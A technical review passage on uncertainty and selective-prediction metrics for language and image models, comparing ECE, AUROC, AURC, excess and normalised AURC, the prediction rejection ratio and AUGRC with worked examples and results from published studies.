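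The number also matters when someone sets the threshold from penalties, as Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026) do in *The ACUTE Protocol*. The earlier rule, which gives 1 point for a right answer and takes away 4 for a wrong one, puts the threshold at 80%. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that following such a threshold is rational only if the confidences are well calibrated.

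The consistency method fails this test badly. On Natural Questions, it gave 74% of the right answers and 37% of the wrong ones a confidence of 1. Since most answers were wrong, only about 52% of the answers with a confidence of 1 were right. On HotpotQA, about 33% of such answers were right. Someone who trusted the stated confidence and applied the 80% threshold would show about 503 of 1,000 Natural Questions answers and lose about 700 points. With the constant confidence of 36%, the same person would abstain every time and lose no points.

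Relabeling the two scores would fix this without changing the ranking. On Natural Questions, answers with a confidence of 0 were right about 18% of the time. If the method gave confidences of 52% and 18% instead of 100% and 0%, its ECE there would be close to zero. But its MacroCE would rise from 31.7 to about 44, worse than temperature scaling, even though the new confidences match the observed accuracy better.

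MacroCE penalizes honest confidence because its penalty is proportional to the size of each confidence error. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating a confidence of 0 or 1 gives a better expected score than stating 0.6. The best choice is 1 when the answer's chance of being right is above the base accuracy, so with a base accuracy of 35%, full confidence can score best even for an answer that is probably wrong. The Brier score squares the errors, which makes an honest 0.6 the best choice. Si and colleagues chose not to square them because they wanted to discourage middling confidence, but they concede that some applications need middling confidence to convey real uncertainty.

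### Reporting ECE with a ranking measure

Recent papers tend to report both ranking and calibration measures. Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, chose AURC as their main measure because a model that gives every answer the same confidence can have an ECE of zero. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, uses AURC for ranking and ECE as a supplementary check. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) also reports ECE separately for different kinds of request, since an average can hide errors on some of them. One system had an ECE of 0.020 overall but 0.077 on its worst kind of request, although part of that difference may be noise from smaller samples.

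Subramani and colleagues compared calibration with the usefulness of the resulting decisions. They scored decisions from 0 to 1, averaged over all thresholds. On requests that required a model to call a function, two baselines had the lowest calibration error, 0.02, and a usefulness of 0.78. A predictor that read the model's internal activations had a higher calibration error, 0.06, but a usefulness of 0.88. (They used a smoothed version of ECE that needs no bins.)

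Training can also produce near-constant confidence unintentionally. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on maths problems, using several methods for stating confidence. One method, CoCA-lite, has the model state its confidence before reasoning. Their own method, CALIBER, has it state one confidence before reasoning and another after answering, and they evaluated the second. The last three datasets in the table came from new domains.

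| Test set | CoCA-lite accuracy | CoCA-lite ECE | CoCA-lite AUROC | CALIBER ECE | CALIBER AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 82.8% | 0.023 | 0.508 | 0.022 | 0.797 |
| GPQA (science) | 61.4% | 0.190 | 0.571 | 0.025 | 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | 62.1% | 0.183 | 0.495 | 0.111 | 0.857 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 4.9% | 0.756 | 0.487 | 0.399 | 0.673 |

On the maths problems, the two methods have almost the same ECE, but CoCA-lite's ranking is barely better than chance. A constant confidence of about 80.5% would produce all four of its ECEs. That confidence happened to be close to the model's accuracy on maths, but it was 76 points too high on SimpleQA.

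Methods with equal ECEs can also have very different AUROCs in a new domain. Another method in the same experiment, COREA-lite, also had an ECE of 0.183 on TriviaQA, but its AUROC was 0.868. On SimpleQA, a third method, DCPO-lite, had a better ECE than CALIBER (0.374 against 0.399) but a worse AUROC (0.599 against 0.673), so the better choice depends on whether a user needs the stated probability or the ranking.

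## How the ranking of methods changes when base accuracy falls

Suppose a model gets fewer questions right in a new domain, but Method A still gives high confidence to 40% of the right answers and 2% of the wrong ones, and Method B to 80% and 20%. Their AUROCs stay at 0.69 and 0.80, so by that measure Method B is better in every domain. The other three measures change with base accuracy.

| Base accuracy | Coverage at 80% accuracy, A | Coverage at 80% accuracy, B | AURC, A | AURC, B | ECE, A | ECE, B |
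|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100% | 100% | 0.099 | 0.084 | 0.163 | 0.130 |
| 60% | 37.7% | 62.1% | 0.231 | 0.210 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 21.6% | 0% | 0.406 | 0.389 | 0.163 | 0.130 |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0.797 | 0.802 | 0.407 | 0.325 |

The ECE columns assume that each group's confidence equals its accuracy when base accuracy is 60%, and that nobody recalibrates the methods afterwards.

At a base accuracy of 40%, Method B does better than Method A on AUROC, AURC and ECE, but it can't answer any questions while meeting the 80% accuracy target. Method A can answer more than a fifth of them. At a base accuracy of 10%, Method A has the better AURC, and coverage at the target no longer distinguishes the two methods.

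### Why coverage reverses first

With a base accuracy of 40%, 1,000 questions produce 400 right answers and 600 wrong ones. Method A's high group has 160 right answers and 12 wrong ones, for an accuracy of 93%. Method B's high group has 320 right and 120 wrong, for an accuracy of 73%. Its low group is less accurate, so no threshold gets Method B to 80% accuracy.

The acceptance condition now requires the system to accept right answers at 6 times the rate of wrong ones, up from 2.67 times at a base accuracy of 60%. The ratio is 20 for Method A's high group and 4 for Method B's.

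At a base accuracy of 50%, Method B's high group is exactly 80% right, so it meets the 80% target and can answer half of all questions. At 49%, it can answer none of them. Method A's high group meets the target until base accuracy falls below 16.7%.

The ranking depends on the target accuracy as well as the domain. At 40% base accuracy, lowering the target from 80% to 70% would lower the required ratio to 3.5, which Method B's high group can meet. Method B would then answer 46.2% of questions and Method A 26.9%.

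### Why AURC reverses much later

For a method with two groups and random order within each, the area has a simple form. Let r be the error rate, u and v the shares of right and wrong answers in the high group, and H the share of all answers in that group:

AURC = r − r(1 − r) × (u − v) × ln(1/H) / (1 − H)

A random ranking has an area of r, so everything after the first minus sign is the method's improvement on random. The difference u − v is 0.38 for Method A and 0.60 for Method B at any base accuracy. The last factor, ln(1/H) / (1 − H), is larger when the high group is smaller. Method A improves more on random than Method B only if its last factor is at least 1.58 times Method B's (0.60/0.38).

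At a base accuracy of 60%, the factor is 1.41 times as large for Method A as for Method B. As base accuracy falls, wrong answers make up more of Method B's high group, so it shrinks more slowly than Method A's. At 10%, Method B's high group has 80 right answers and 180 wrong ones per 1,000 questions, while Method A's has 40 right and 18 wrong. The factor is then 1.66 times as large for Method A, which is enough to rank it above Method B. The order changes at a base accuracy of about 16.4%.

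As base accuracy falls from 50% to 16.7%, only Method A can meet an 80% target, but Method B has the better AURC throughout. Method A gets the better AURC only just below 16.7%, where it can no longer meet the target either. The two limits are this close only because of the numbers in this example, but the late switch has a more general cause, which is that AURC averages over all coverages and Method B has the lower risk at most of them.

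Base accuracy also affects AURC much more than the choice of method does. When accuracy falls from 60% to 40%, each method's AURC rises by about 0.18, while the difference between the two methods is never much more than 0.02.

### Why ECE favours Method B

When base accuracy falls to 40%, both groups of both methods are overconfident, so ECE equals the mean confidence minus the base accuracy. The mean confidence falls only because some answers move from the high group to the low one. In Method A, 7.6% of all answers move, which lowers the mean confidence from 60% to 56.3%. In Method B, 12% move and the two groups' confidences are further apart, so the mean falls to 53.0%.

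ECE rises by 0.81 points for Method A and 0.65 points for Method B for every point that base accuracy moves in either direction, so the table has the same ECE values at 80% and 40%. At 80% the methods are underconfident, and a user who relied on the stated confidence would reject too many answers, while at 40% the same user would accept too many.

### Do the shares stay the same?

The calculation assumes that the methods sort right and wrong answers in fixed proportions. Some recent evidence supports this. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) tested five language models on three question answering datasets, ranging from general to specialised. Accuracy was lower on more specialised datasets and with smaller models, while Calibration-AUC, a ranking measure, stayed stable. The comparison used the best scoring method for each model and dataset, so the results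 for individual methods may have changed more than this comparison shows.

When Terven and colleagues moved their selector from TriviaQA to NQ-Open, its AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.787. The AUROC of the answering model's own estimate of whether its answer was right fell from 0.779 to 0.648. A real change of domain can therefore lower base accuracy and also weaken a method's ability to rank right answers above wrong ones.

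### Floors and ceilings

Both methods have the same coverage at 80% accuracy in the top and bottom rows of the first table. At a base accuracy of 80%, neither method needs to abstain. At 10%, neither can meet the target, even though 69% of the answers in Method A's high group are right, compared with only 31% in Method B's.

The methods differ again when the target accuracy changes. At the highest base accuracy, with a target of 90%, Method A answers 47.4% of questions and Method B answers 75.0%. At the lowest base accuracy, with a target of 60%, Method A answers 6.8% and Method B still answers none. A paper that uses one fixed target for every domain may find ties in the easiest and hardest domains, but these ties are not evidence that the methods are equally good.

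Real models also reach the floor. In *Post-Abstention*, Varshney and Baral (2023) trained BERT-mini, a very small model with 11.3 million parameters, on SQuAD and tested it on ten new domains, using MaxProb as the confidence score. They chose a model this small because they were studying second attempts at declined questions and needed it to decline many. The next table gives coverage and risk at a loose and a strict threshold for some of the datasets.

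| Dataset | Coverage at 0.2 | Risk at 0.2 | Coverage at 0.68 | Risk at 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (source domain) | 96.7% | 32.5% | 47.9% | 15.4% |
| RelationExtraction | 97.6% | 44.5% | 54.1% | 24.2% |
| Natural Questions | 92.4% | 63.8% | 41.7% | 45.3% |
| HotpotQA | 97.5% | 67.7% | 49.3% | 58.3% |
| SearchQA | 96.2% | 86.7% | 34.5% | 82.6% |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 95.7% | 88.5% | 43.1% | 85.0% |

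On SearchQA, the strict threshold withholds nearly two-thirds of the answers and lowers risk by only four points. Base accuracy there is about 13%, so reaching 80% accuracy would require accepting right answers at about 27 times the rate of wrong ones. Accuracy did not reach 80% on any of the ten new domains at the seven thresholds that Varshney and Baral list. Stricter thresholds might have reached 80% on some domains, but with far fewer answers.

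AURC also struggles to separate methods when almost every answer is wrong. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) studied a different task, labelling names in financial text, and counted a sentence as wrong if it contained any error. On familiar text, answering only the most confident 40% of sentences cut risk from 34.3% to below 2%. On the least familiar text, about 95% of sentences contained an error, and the confidence scores had AURCs between 0.92 and 0.95. A random ranking would score about 0.95, so there was almost no room for one method to beat another.

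### A reversal in the 2020 experiment

The clearest published reversal on fixed answers is between the two weakest methods tested by Kamath and colleagues, the calibrator without BERT's probabilities and the variance under test-time dropout. The calibrator has the smaller area under the risk-coverage curve (26.41 against 28.13, where lower is better). The two have nearly equal coverage at 80% accuracy (24.57% against 24.50%), but dropout variance has much higher coverage at 90% accuracy (15.40% against 0.08%).

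Without the probabilities, the calibrator uses only the lengths of the passage and the answer. Kamath and colleagues point out that passage length differs greatly between datasets, so the calibrator can probably do little more than separate SQuAD questions from the others. A score that did only this, but perfectly, would have an area of 25.5 on these test sets, close to the calibrator's 26.41. This score would rank the SQuAD answers highest, and 80.95% of those are right, which is just enough for an 80% accuracy target but far too low for 90%.

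The narrow margin also makes the 24.57% hard to interpret. It is an average over 20 domain pairings, and a score of this kind would have coverage of about 50% if it just met the target and close to zero if it just missed, so the average may include pairings of both kinds.

Dropout variance shows the opposite pattern. Many of the answers it ranks highest are right, but it orders the rest poorly. A probability that stays low in all 30 runs also has low variance, so some doubtful answers probably rank high too.

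In this example the target rises while base accuracy stays the same, but a fall in base accuracy affects the acceptance condition in the same way. A 90% target at the pooled base accuracy of about 60% requires a ratio of 6, and so does an 80% target at a base accuracy of 40%. If both methods kept their shares in a domain with 40% base accuracy, dropout variance could answer about 12% of questions at 80% accuracy and the calibrator almost none, although the two looked equally good at that target when base accuracy was about 60%.

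In a newer example, also on fixed answers, Terven and colleagues' selector had a better AUROC and Brier score than the model's own estimate on both TriviaQA and NQ-Open. They then applied a scoring rule that gives 0.15 for a right answer, subtracts 0.85 for a wrong one and gives nothing for an abstention. Under this rule, the selector scored higher than the model's estimate on TriviaQA (0.0078 against 0.0002 per question) but lower on NQ-Open (−0.0082 against −0.0017).

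The second result is little evidence in favour of the model's own estimate, because the model answered only one of 500 questions when using it and got that one wrong. The selector answered 4.3% of the questions and got about a third of those wrong, and both methods did worse than a system that always abstained would have.

### The 2022 comparison

Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022), in *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*, tested whether more elaborate methods consistently beat MaxProb. The methods were test-time dropout, label smoothing (a training technique) and three kinds of calibrator. The tests used BERT-base and 17 datasets covering question answering, natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) and duplicate detection.

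In familiar domains, most methods beat MaxProb slightly, and the reported average gain for dropout on inference was 0.28 points of AURC × 100. The reported improvement was negligible out of domain, at 0.08 points, and became a loss on adversarial test sets.

The average gain of 0.28 matches the paper's detailed results for dropout with 10 runs, while the version with 30 runs gained 0.51. On out-of-domain inference, the 30-run version was on average 0.08 points worse than MaxProb.

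The question answering results were better than the summary suggests. Dropout with 30 runs lowered the area from 6.71 to 6.00 on SQuAD, and from 46.73 to 44.35 on average over new domains. The random forest calibrator lowered it by 0.56 and 0.80 points. A calibrator built on BERT, which read the whole text, did far worse than MaxProb in both settings, with areas of 14.72 and 60.31. Part of dropout's gain may come from better answers, since it combines many predictions.

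The order of these methods was therefore the same in the source domain and the new ones, even though most AURC values were about seven times larger in the new domains. This fits the calculation for Methods A and B, in which the ranking by AURC is slow to reverse. Varshney and colleagues reported no other measure, so their results don't show whether the ranking by coverage at a target accuracy reversed.

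Their calibrators were also trained only on data from the source domain, unlike the best one in the 2020 experiment. They tested each new domain separately, and Kamath and colleagues had found hardly any gain from a calibrator in that setting either.

### When a method changes the answers

Training can change both a model's answers and its confidence in them. If such a model has a lower AURC, the cause may be that it knows more, with no improvement in how it abstains. Zhang and colleagues separate the two effects by comparing systems at the same coverage c and counting from the original model's answers:

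Risk = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate. G_ans is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong.

Suppose the original model gets 600 of 1,000 questions wrong, and the new system answers 500 and withholds the rest. If the original model got 450 of the withheld questions wrong, 150 errors remain among the 500 answers and risk is 30%. If training also corrects a net 50 of those answers, 100 errors remain and risk is 20%, even though the abstention decisions are equally good in both cases.

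Zhang and colleagues applied this to TruthRL, which trains a model to either answer or abstain. On average over three models and three datasets, 84.3% of the questions it declined to answer were ones the original model got wrong. Semantic entropy, applied to the original model at the same coverage, reached 84.6%. TruthRL still had lower risk because its answers were better.

Training for accuracy alone gave a similar result. It raised accuracy in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 2.4 to 5.9 points. AURC improved (fell) in 28 of 36 comparisons, but in many of those AUROC fell too. When Zhang and colleagues kept the trained model's answers fixed and changed only the confidence score, a higher AUROC generally came with a lower AURC. Much of the apparent conflict between the two measures therefore comes from comparing models that give different answers.

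Which model looks better can also depend on coverage. The next table gives risk for Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions before and after accuracy training. The probe is a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input, and Zhang and colleagues refitted it after the accuracy training.

| Coverage | Semantic entropy, before | Semantic entropy, after | Probe, before | Probe, after |
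|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.7% | 19.8% | 36.9% | 28.2% | 23.8% |
| 32.5% | 34.5% | 40.6% | 38.7% | 31.1% |
| 47.0% | 43.8% | 42.2% | 45.5% | 36.9% |
| 51.7% | 46.8% | 44.0% | 48.0% | 39.3% |

With semantic entropy, training lowers risk at the two higher coverages and raises it at the two lower ones. The trained model gives more right answers but also more wrong answers that it repeats across samples. With the refitted probe, training lowers risk at all four coverages.

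The 2020 experiment contains a smaller reversal of this kind. One system retrained BERT on questions from the known new domain and averaged its probabilities under dropout. Another kept the original BERT and added a calibrator that used dropout outputs and was trained only on SQuAD. The retrained system had the better area (17.72 against 17.84) and more coverage at 80% accuracy (59.60% against 58.35%). At 90% accuracy, the system with the calibrator had more coverage (34.27% against 30.40%). Since the two systems give different answers, these figures don't show which one ranks its answers better.

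### Training for confidence in one domain

*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* reports accuracy, ECE, AUROC and selective measures separately for each domain, which few papers do. It compares five versions of each of three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One version is the unmodified model. RLVR was trained with a reward for right answers only, while RD and RLCR were trained to state their confidence. CSR, the paper's own method, rewards a model when its right answers to a question agree with its other samples and its wrong answers don't.

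Training used HotpotQA, and testing used 1,000 questions from each of HotpotQA and three new domains, with no passages to read. Accuracy was lowest on HotpotQA, the source domain, in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and version. The experiment therefore tests whether confidence carries over to new domains, but base accuracy seldom fell in those domains.

The paper reports the area under the accuracy-coverage curve, which equals one minus AURC. The results below are for Qwen in the source domain and one new domain.

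| Version | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | AURC, HotpotQA | ECE, MS MARCO | AUROC, MS MARCO | AURC, MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.305 | 0.841 | 0.583 | 0.295 | 0.704 | 0.565 |
| RLVR | 0.301 | 0.837 | 0.556 | 0.287 | 0.709 | 0.557 |
| RD | 0.161 | 0.824 | 0.548 | 0.101 | 0.653 | 0.595 |
| RLCR | 0.237 | 0.753 | 0.646 | 0.203 | 0.703 | 0.550 |
| CSR | 0.115 | 0.926 | 0.531 | 0.156 | 0.800 | 0.496 |

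On HotpotQA, CSR ranks first on calibration error (ECE), AUROC and AURC, and RD ranks second on ECE and AURC. On MS MARCO, a set of web search questions, RD has the best ECE but the worst AUROC and AURC, so someone choosing by ECE alone would pick the version that is worst at deciding when to abstain.

CSR was best on all three measures in six of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. Results for the other six were split.

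| Model and test set | Best ECE | Best AUROC | Best AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, HotpotQA (source domain) | CSR | RD | CSR |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | RLCR | CSR | CSR |
| Mistral, MS MARCO | RD | CSR | CSR |
| Mistral, NQ-Open | CSR | RD | CSR |
| Qwen, MS MARCO | RD | CSR | CSR |
| Llama, MS MARCO | CSR | CSR | RLVR |

The measures agreed in two of the three source-domain cases and four of the nine others. The paper's second selective measure is the average share of all questions that a system both answers and gets wrong. It gave the same winner as AURC in every case except Llama on MS MARCO, where the unmodified model scored best. The AURC differences in that case were small, with RLVR at 0.485, CSR at 0.492 and the unmodified model at 0.495.

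A method that changes the model's answers can rank best on one metric and worst on another, as RD did with Mistral on NQ-Open. RD had the best AUROC, 0.790, but by far the worst AURC, 0.628, compared with 0.373 for CSR. Its accuracy was only 19.3%, against 42.7% for CSR. RD had learned to decline 27.6% of the questions, and the graders counted each refusal as a wrong answer. Refusals lower accuracy and so worsen AURC, but they also raise AUROC if the model gives them low confidence, because they are wrong answers that are easy to rank last.

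Close results warrant caution because the versions differ in what counts as right as well as in training. For the unmodified model, RLVR and CSR, the paper drew 16 answers per question and counted the question as right if at least half of them were. For RD and RLCR, it graded a single answer.

Most of the gains shrank outside the source domain. Averaged over the three models, CSR reduced ECE by 63.8% on HotpotQA and 31.1% on the other datasets, while RD reduced it by 49.5% and 7.0%. RD improved AUROC by 11.0% on HotpotQA but had almost no effect on it on the other datasets.

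*CALIBER* also reports that the best method depends on the measure. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the paper's own training method had the best ECE on all four test sets, but had or tied for the best AUROC on only two.

### Different confidence scores for the same answers

The semantic-reward paper also applies five confidence scores to the same sets of sampled answers, so differences between the scores' results are not due to changes in the answers. Semantic entropy and semantic density use a language model to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. The other three scores measure how many words the answers share. One takes the average overlap, one converts the overlap into a probability with Bayes' rule, and one gives it to a random forest together with the model's own probabilities. These are the results for the unmodified Llama model, which answered 18.8% of HotpotQA questions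 and 35.8% of MS MARCO questions correctly.

| Confidence score | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, MS MARCO | AUROC, MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.020 | 0.806 | 0.025 | 0.613 |
| Bayes' rule | 0.203 | 0.758 | 0.239 | 0.584 |
| Average word overlap | 0.253 | 0.717 | 0.069 | 0.603 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.295 | 0.705 | 0.200 | 0.706 |
| Semantic density | 0.342 | 0.693 | 0.254 | 0.706 |

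On HotpotQA, the five scores rank in the same order by ECE and AUROC. On MS MARCO, the random forest still has by far the best ECE, but both meaning-based scores clearly beat it on AUROC. Average word overlap has the second-best ECE but the second-worst AUROC.

The likely cause is the form of the answers. HotpotQA answers are mostly short names, which a model repeats word for word when its uncertainty is low. MS MARCO answers are often full sentences, and two sentences with the same meaning may share few words. Word overlap is then a poor indicator of whether an answer is right, but low overlap still produces low confidence, which matches the low accuracy on a dataset where most answers are wrong.

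Base accuracy was higher on MS MARCO than on HotpotQA, so a fall in accuracy can't explain this reversal. The random forest's low ECE is weak evidence that its calibration would hold outside this evaluation, because the researchers fitted the forest to graded answers from the same evaluation and held out only the questions it was scoring.

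## Measures that separate abstention from base accuracy

AURC rises when a model gets fewer questions right, even if its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones as well as before. A worse AURC in a new domain may therefore come from worse answers, worse confidence ranking or both. Several later measures are meant to remove the effect of base accuracy or control how much it counts.

### Excess AURC

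Base accuracy alone determines the best possible AURC for a set of answers. Geifman and colleagues subtract it so that scores from problems with different error rates can be compared:

Excess AURC = AURC − best possible AURC

Excess AURC is the AURC minus the lowest AURC possible at the same base accuracy, so a perfect ranking has an excess of 0 at any base accuracy. In Kamath and colleagues' experiment, retraining BERT cut MaxProb's AURC × 100 by 0.93, but the lowest possible value fell by 0.81, so the excess fell only from 10.90 to 10.78. The calibrator cut the excess by 2.07 without changing the answers.

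The subtraction gives every perfect ranking the same score, but a random ranking's score still depends on base accuracy. Its excess is −a × ln(a), where a is base accuracy, which gives 0.179 at 80% accuracy and 0.367 at 40%. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023), a study of 523 image classifiers, gives an example of two models with AURCs of 0.8 and 0.2, whose best possible areas are 0.482 and 0.022. These figures fit models with about 20% and 80% accuracy that rank their answers at random. A good ranking measure should score them equally, but their excess AURCs are 0.318 and 0.178.

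Researchers still use the measure for language models. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports that semantic entropy applied to a small Llama model had an excess of 0.045 on TriviaQA, 0.163 on the biomedical dataset BioASQ and 0.210 on MedicalQA. These values can't be compared directly, because a random ranking's excess, −a × ln(a), differs between the datasets. However, that excess is never above 0.368, so on MedicalQA semantic entropy was more than halfway from the perfect ranking to a random one, whatever the model's accuracy.

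### Normalised AURC

Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, point out that an AURC of 0.05 can be perfect for one model and random for another. It is nearly perfect for a model with 30% errors, and no better than chance for one with 5%. Their normalised AURC fixes both ends of the scale:

Normalised AURC = (AURC − best possible AURC) / (error rate − best possible AURC)

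A random ranking has an AURC equal to the error rate, so its normalised AURC is 1, while that of a perfect ranking is 0. Excess AURC and normalised AURC can order methods differently from AURC only when the methods' answers differ, because on fixed answers they subtract or divide by the same constants for every method.

The normalised version, which Cattelan and Silva describe as suitable for comparing different classifiers, fixes the two ends of the scale, but scores between them still change with base accuracy. The next table keeps Method A's and Method B's shares of right and wrong answers constant, so their AUROCs stay at 0.69 and 0.80.

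| Base accuracy | Excess, random ranking | Excess, A | Excess, B | Normalised, A | Normalised, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.179 | 0.077 | 0.063 | 0.432 | 0.352 |
| 60% | 0.306 | 0.137 | 0.117 | 0.448 | 0.381 |
| 40% | 0.367 | 0.173 | 0.155 | 0.471 | 0.424 |
| 10% | 0.230 | 0.127 | 0.132 | 0.551 | 0.573 |

As base accuracy falls from 60% to 40%, normalised AURC rises from 0.448 to 0.471 for Method A and from 0.381 to 0.424 for Method B. The share of errors in Method B's high group grows from 14% to 27%, while a perfect ranking still starts with only correct answers. AURC gives the most weight to the top of the ranking, so Method B falls further behind the perfect ranking. Excess AURC is even harder to interpret because it rises and then falls.

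Cattelan and Silva tuned the confidence scores of 84 image classifiers and found that, after tuning, the more accurate classifiers tended to have lower normalised AURCs. EfficientNet-V2-XL, an accurate classifier, had a normalised AURC of 0.440 with its own probabilities. Rescaling its raw scores separately for each image and using the largest one as confidence lowered this to 0.169. VGG16, an older and less accurate classifier, scored 0.184 without tuning, and no method improved it noticeably.

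All the classifiers also scored worse on ImageNetV2, a newly collected set of similar pictures. Cattelan and Silva attribute this to the drop in accuracy, and they interpret the general pattern to mean that better classifiers are better at predicting their own failures. They may be right, but Methods A and B show the same pattern with no change in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. Part of the correlation may therefore be arithmetic, and comparing AUROCs on the two sets of pictures would help show how much.

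The two corrections can give opposite results for the same change. In the 2020 experiment, MaxProb's normalised AURC, calculated from averages over the domain pairings, was about 0.358 before the retraining and 0.363 after it. The ranking therefore became slightly better by one measure and slightly worse by the other. Both differences are tiny, so the safest conclusion is that retraining left the quality of the ranking about the same.

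### The prediction rejection ratio

Suppose an expert answers every question that the system declines and always gets it right. The more questions the expert takes over, the fewer errors remain. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, plot the remaining errors, as a share of all questions, against the share of questions handed over. Handing over questions at random reduces the errors in a straight line. A perfect ranking removes them all as soon as the share handed over equals the error rate. The prediction rejection ratio compares the method with these two lines:

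Prediction rejection ratio = (area between random and the method) / (area between random and perfect)

When every answer is either right or wrong, this ratio equals 2 × AUROC − 1, so it is 0.38 for Method A and 0.60 for Method B at any base accuracy. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) describes the ratio as independent of classification performance. This version is independent in the same sense that AUROC is.

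Later papers use the name for different measures. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) omits the expert and plots the average quality of the remaining answers. Over the full range, this version equals one minus normalised AURC, so it changes with base accuracy. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) also uses the average quality of the remaining answers, but stops once the system has rejected half of all answers, because rejecting more is rarely practical. Using average quality has the advantage of allowing graded scores, as in translation or summarization.

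At a base accuracy of 60%, the three versions give these results.

| Version of the ratio | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors over all questions | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Quality of remaining answers, full range | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Quality of remaining answers, up to 50% rejected | 0.22 | 0.57 |

Method B leads each time, but by anywhere from 0.07 to 0.35. Ratios from different papers can be compared only if each paper states what it plots and where the plot stops.

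### AUGRC: counting errors over all questions

Traub and colleagues keep base accuracy in the score but change the way errors count. Their generalised risk divides the number of wrong answers shown by the number of all questions, including those the system declined:

Generalised risk = E / N = coverage × risk

In the ten-answer example, one of the three most confident answers is wrong, so ordinary risk at that coverage is 33% and generalised risk is 10%. The next two answers are right, so ordinary risk falls to 20% and generalised risk stays at 10%. Generalised risk never falls as coverage rises, because showing another answer can't remove an earlier error.

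The area under this curve is the AUGRC, and lower is better. It is the share of all questions that get a wrong answer, averaged over all coverages. Traub and colleagues argue that it is better than AURC for developing general methods. Ordinary risk is the chance that an accepted answer is wrong, which is useful to someone who has received that answer. A developer wants to know how often any incoming question will lead to an undetected error, including questions the system may later decline.

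AUGRC depends only on base accuracy and AUROC. To see why, draw two answers at random and set the threshold at the confidence of the second. Doing this repeatedly is the same as choosing the coverage at random, so AUGRC is the probability that the first answer is wrong and at least as confident as the second. This can happen in two ways:

- Both answers are wrong, with probability (1 − acc)², where acc is base accuracy. The first is the more confident one half of the time, which contributes ½(1 − acc)².
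- The first answer is wrong and the second is right, with probability acc × (1 − acc). The wrong answer is the more confident one with probability 1 − AUROC.

Adding the two gives the formula of Traub and colleagues:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)²

For the ten answers, AUROC is 0.75 and base accuracy is 60%, so AUGRC is 0.25 × 0.24 + 0.08, or 0.14. A perfect ranking would leave only the second term, 0.08. A random ranking would give half the error rate, 0.20. The highest possible value is 0.5, for a model that gets every question wrong.

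Averaging the ten generalised risks gives 0.16. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) explains that joining the points of the curve with straight lines gives the same result as the formula, while taking the value at the end of each step, as this average does, adds the error rate divided by 2n. Here that adds 0.02. The addition is the same for every method that ranks the same answers, but it differs between models with different error rates, so it can reverse a close comparison on a small test set.

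### What follows from the formula

When abstention methods are compared on the same answers, accuracy is constant and AUGRC falls linearly as AUROC rises, so the two measures always rank the methods identically. Reporting both therefore adds no evidence about which method better separates correct from incorrect answers.

AUGRC also shares AUROC's main weakness. The three ten-answer rankings with an AUROC of 0.75 all have an AUGRC of 0.14, although their coverages at 90% accuracy are 20%, 0% and 40%. When base accuracy falls to 40%, Method B has the better AUGRC (0.228 against 0.254), but only Method A can answer any questions at 80% accuracy. AUGRC gives confident errors less weight than AURC does, which makes it less sensitive both to a few mislabeled answers and to real errors at the top of the ranking. In a list of 1,000 answers, an error at rank 1 counts about twice as much as one at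 rank 500 in AUGRC, compared with about eleven times as much in AURC.

The measure differs from AUROC when the answers change, because a gain in accuracy can then make up for a loss in ranking quality. The formula determines how large a gain is needed. The next table shows how many points of AUROC (one point is 0.01) have the same effect on the measure as one point of accuracy, starting from an AUROC of 0.80.

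| Base accuracy | AUROC points worth one point of accuracy |
|---|---|
| 80% | 2.0 |
| 60% | 1.8 |
| 40% | 2.3 |
| 20% | 4.25 |
| 10% | 8.2 |

Ranking affects AUGRC less when accuracy is low because there are fewer pairs of one right and one wrong answer to put in order. At a base accuracy of 10%, Method B's AUGRC is 0.423, and a perfect ranking would lower it only to 0.405. In a domain this hard, differences in AUGRC mostly reflect differences in accuracy.

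Tan and colleagues' two Qwen3 models are a useful test because training on maths raised accuracy but lowered AUROC. Putting their averages into the formula gives an AUGRC of about 0.135 before training and 0.091 after. The drop in AUROC alone would have raised AUGRC by 0.015, but the gain in accuracy lowered it by 0.059. AUGRC is therefore lower, and so better, for the trained model, whose answers are also more reliable for a user.

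Subtracting the best possible value from AUGRC leaves (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc), which still depends on accuracy. Dividing this difference by the same difference for a random ranking gives 2 × (1 − AUROC). Normalised AUGRC therefore depends only on AUROC, while normalised AURC still varies with accuracy.

### How much the choice changes published rankings

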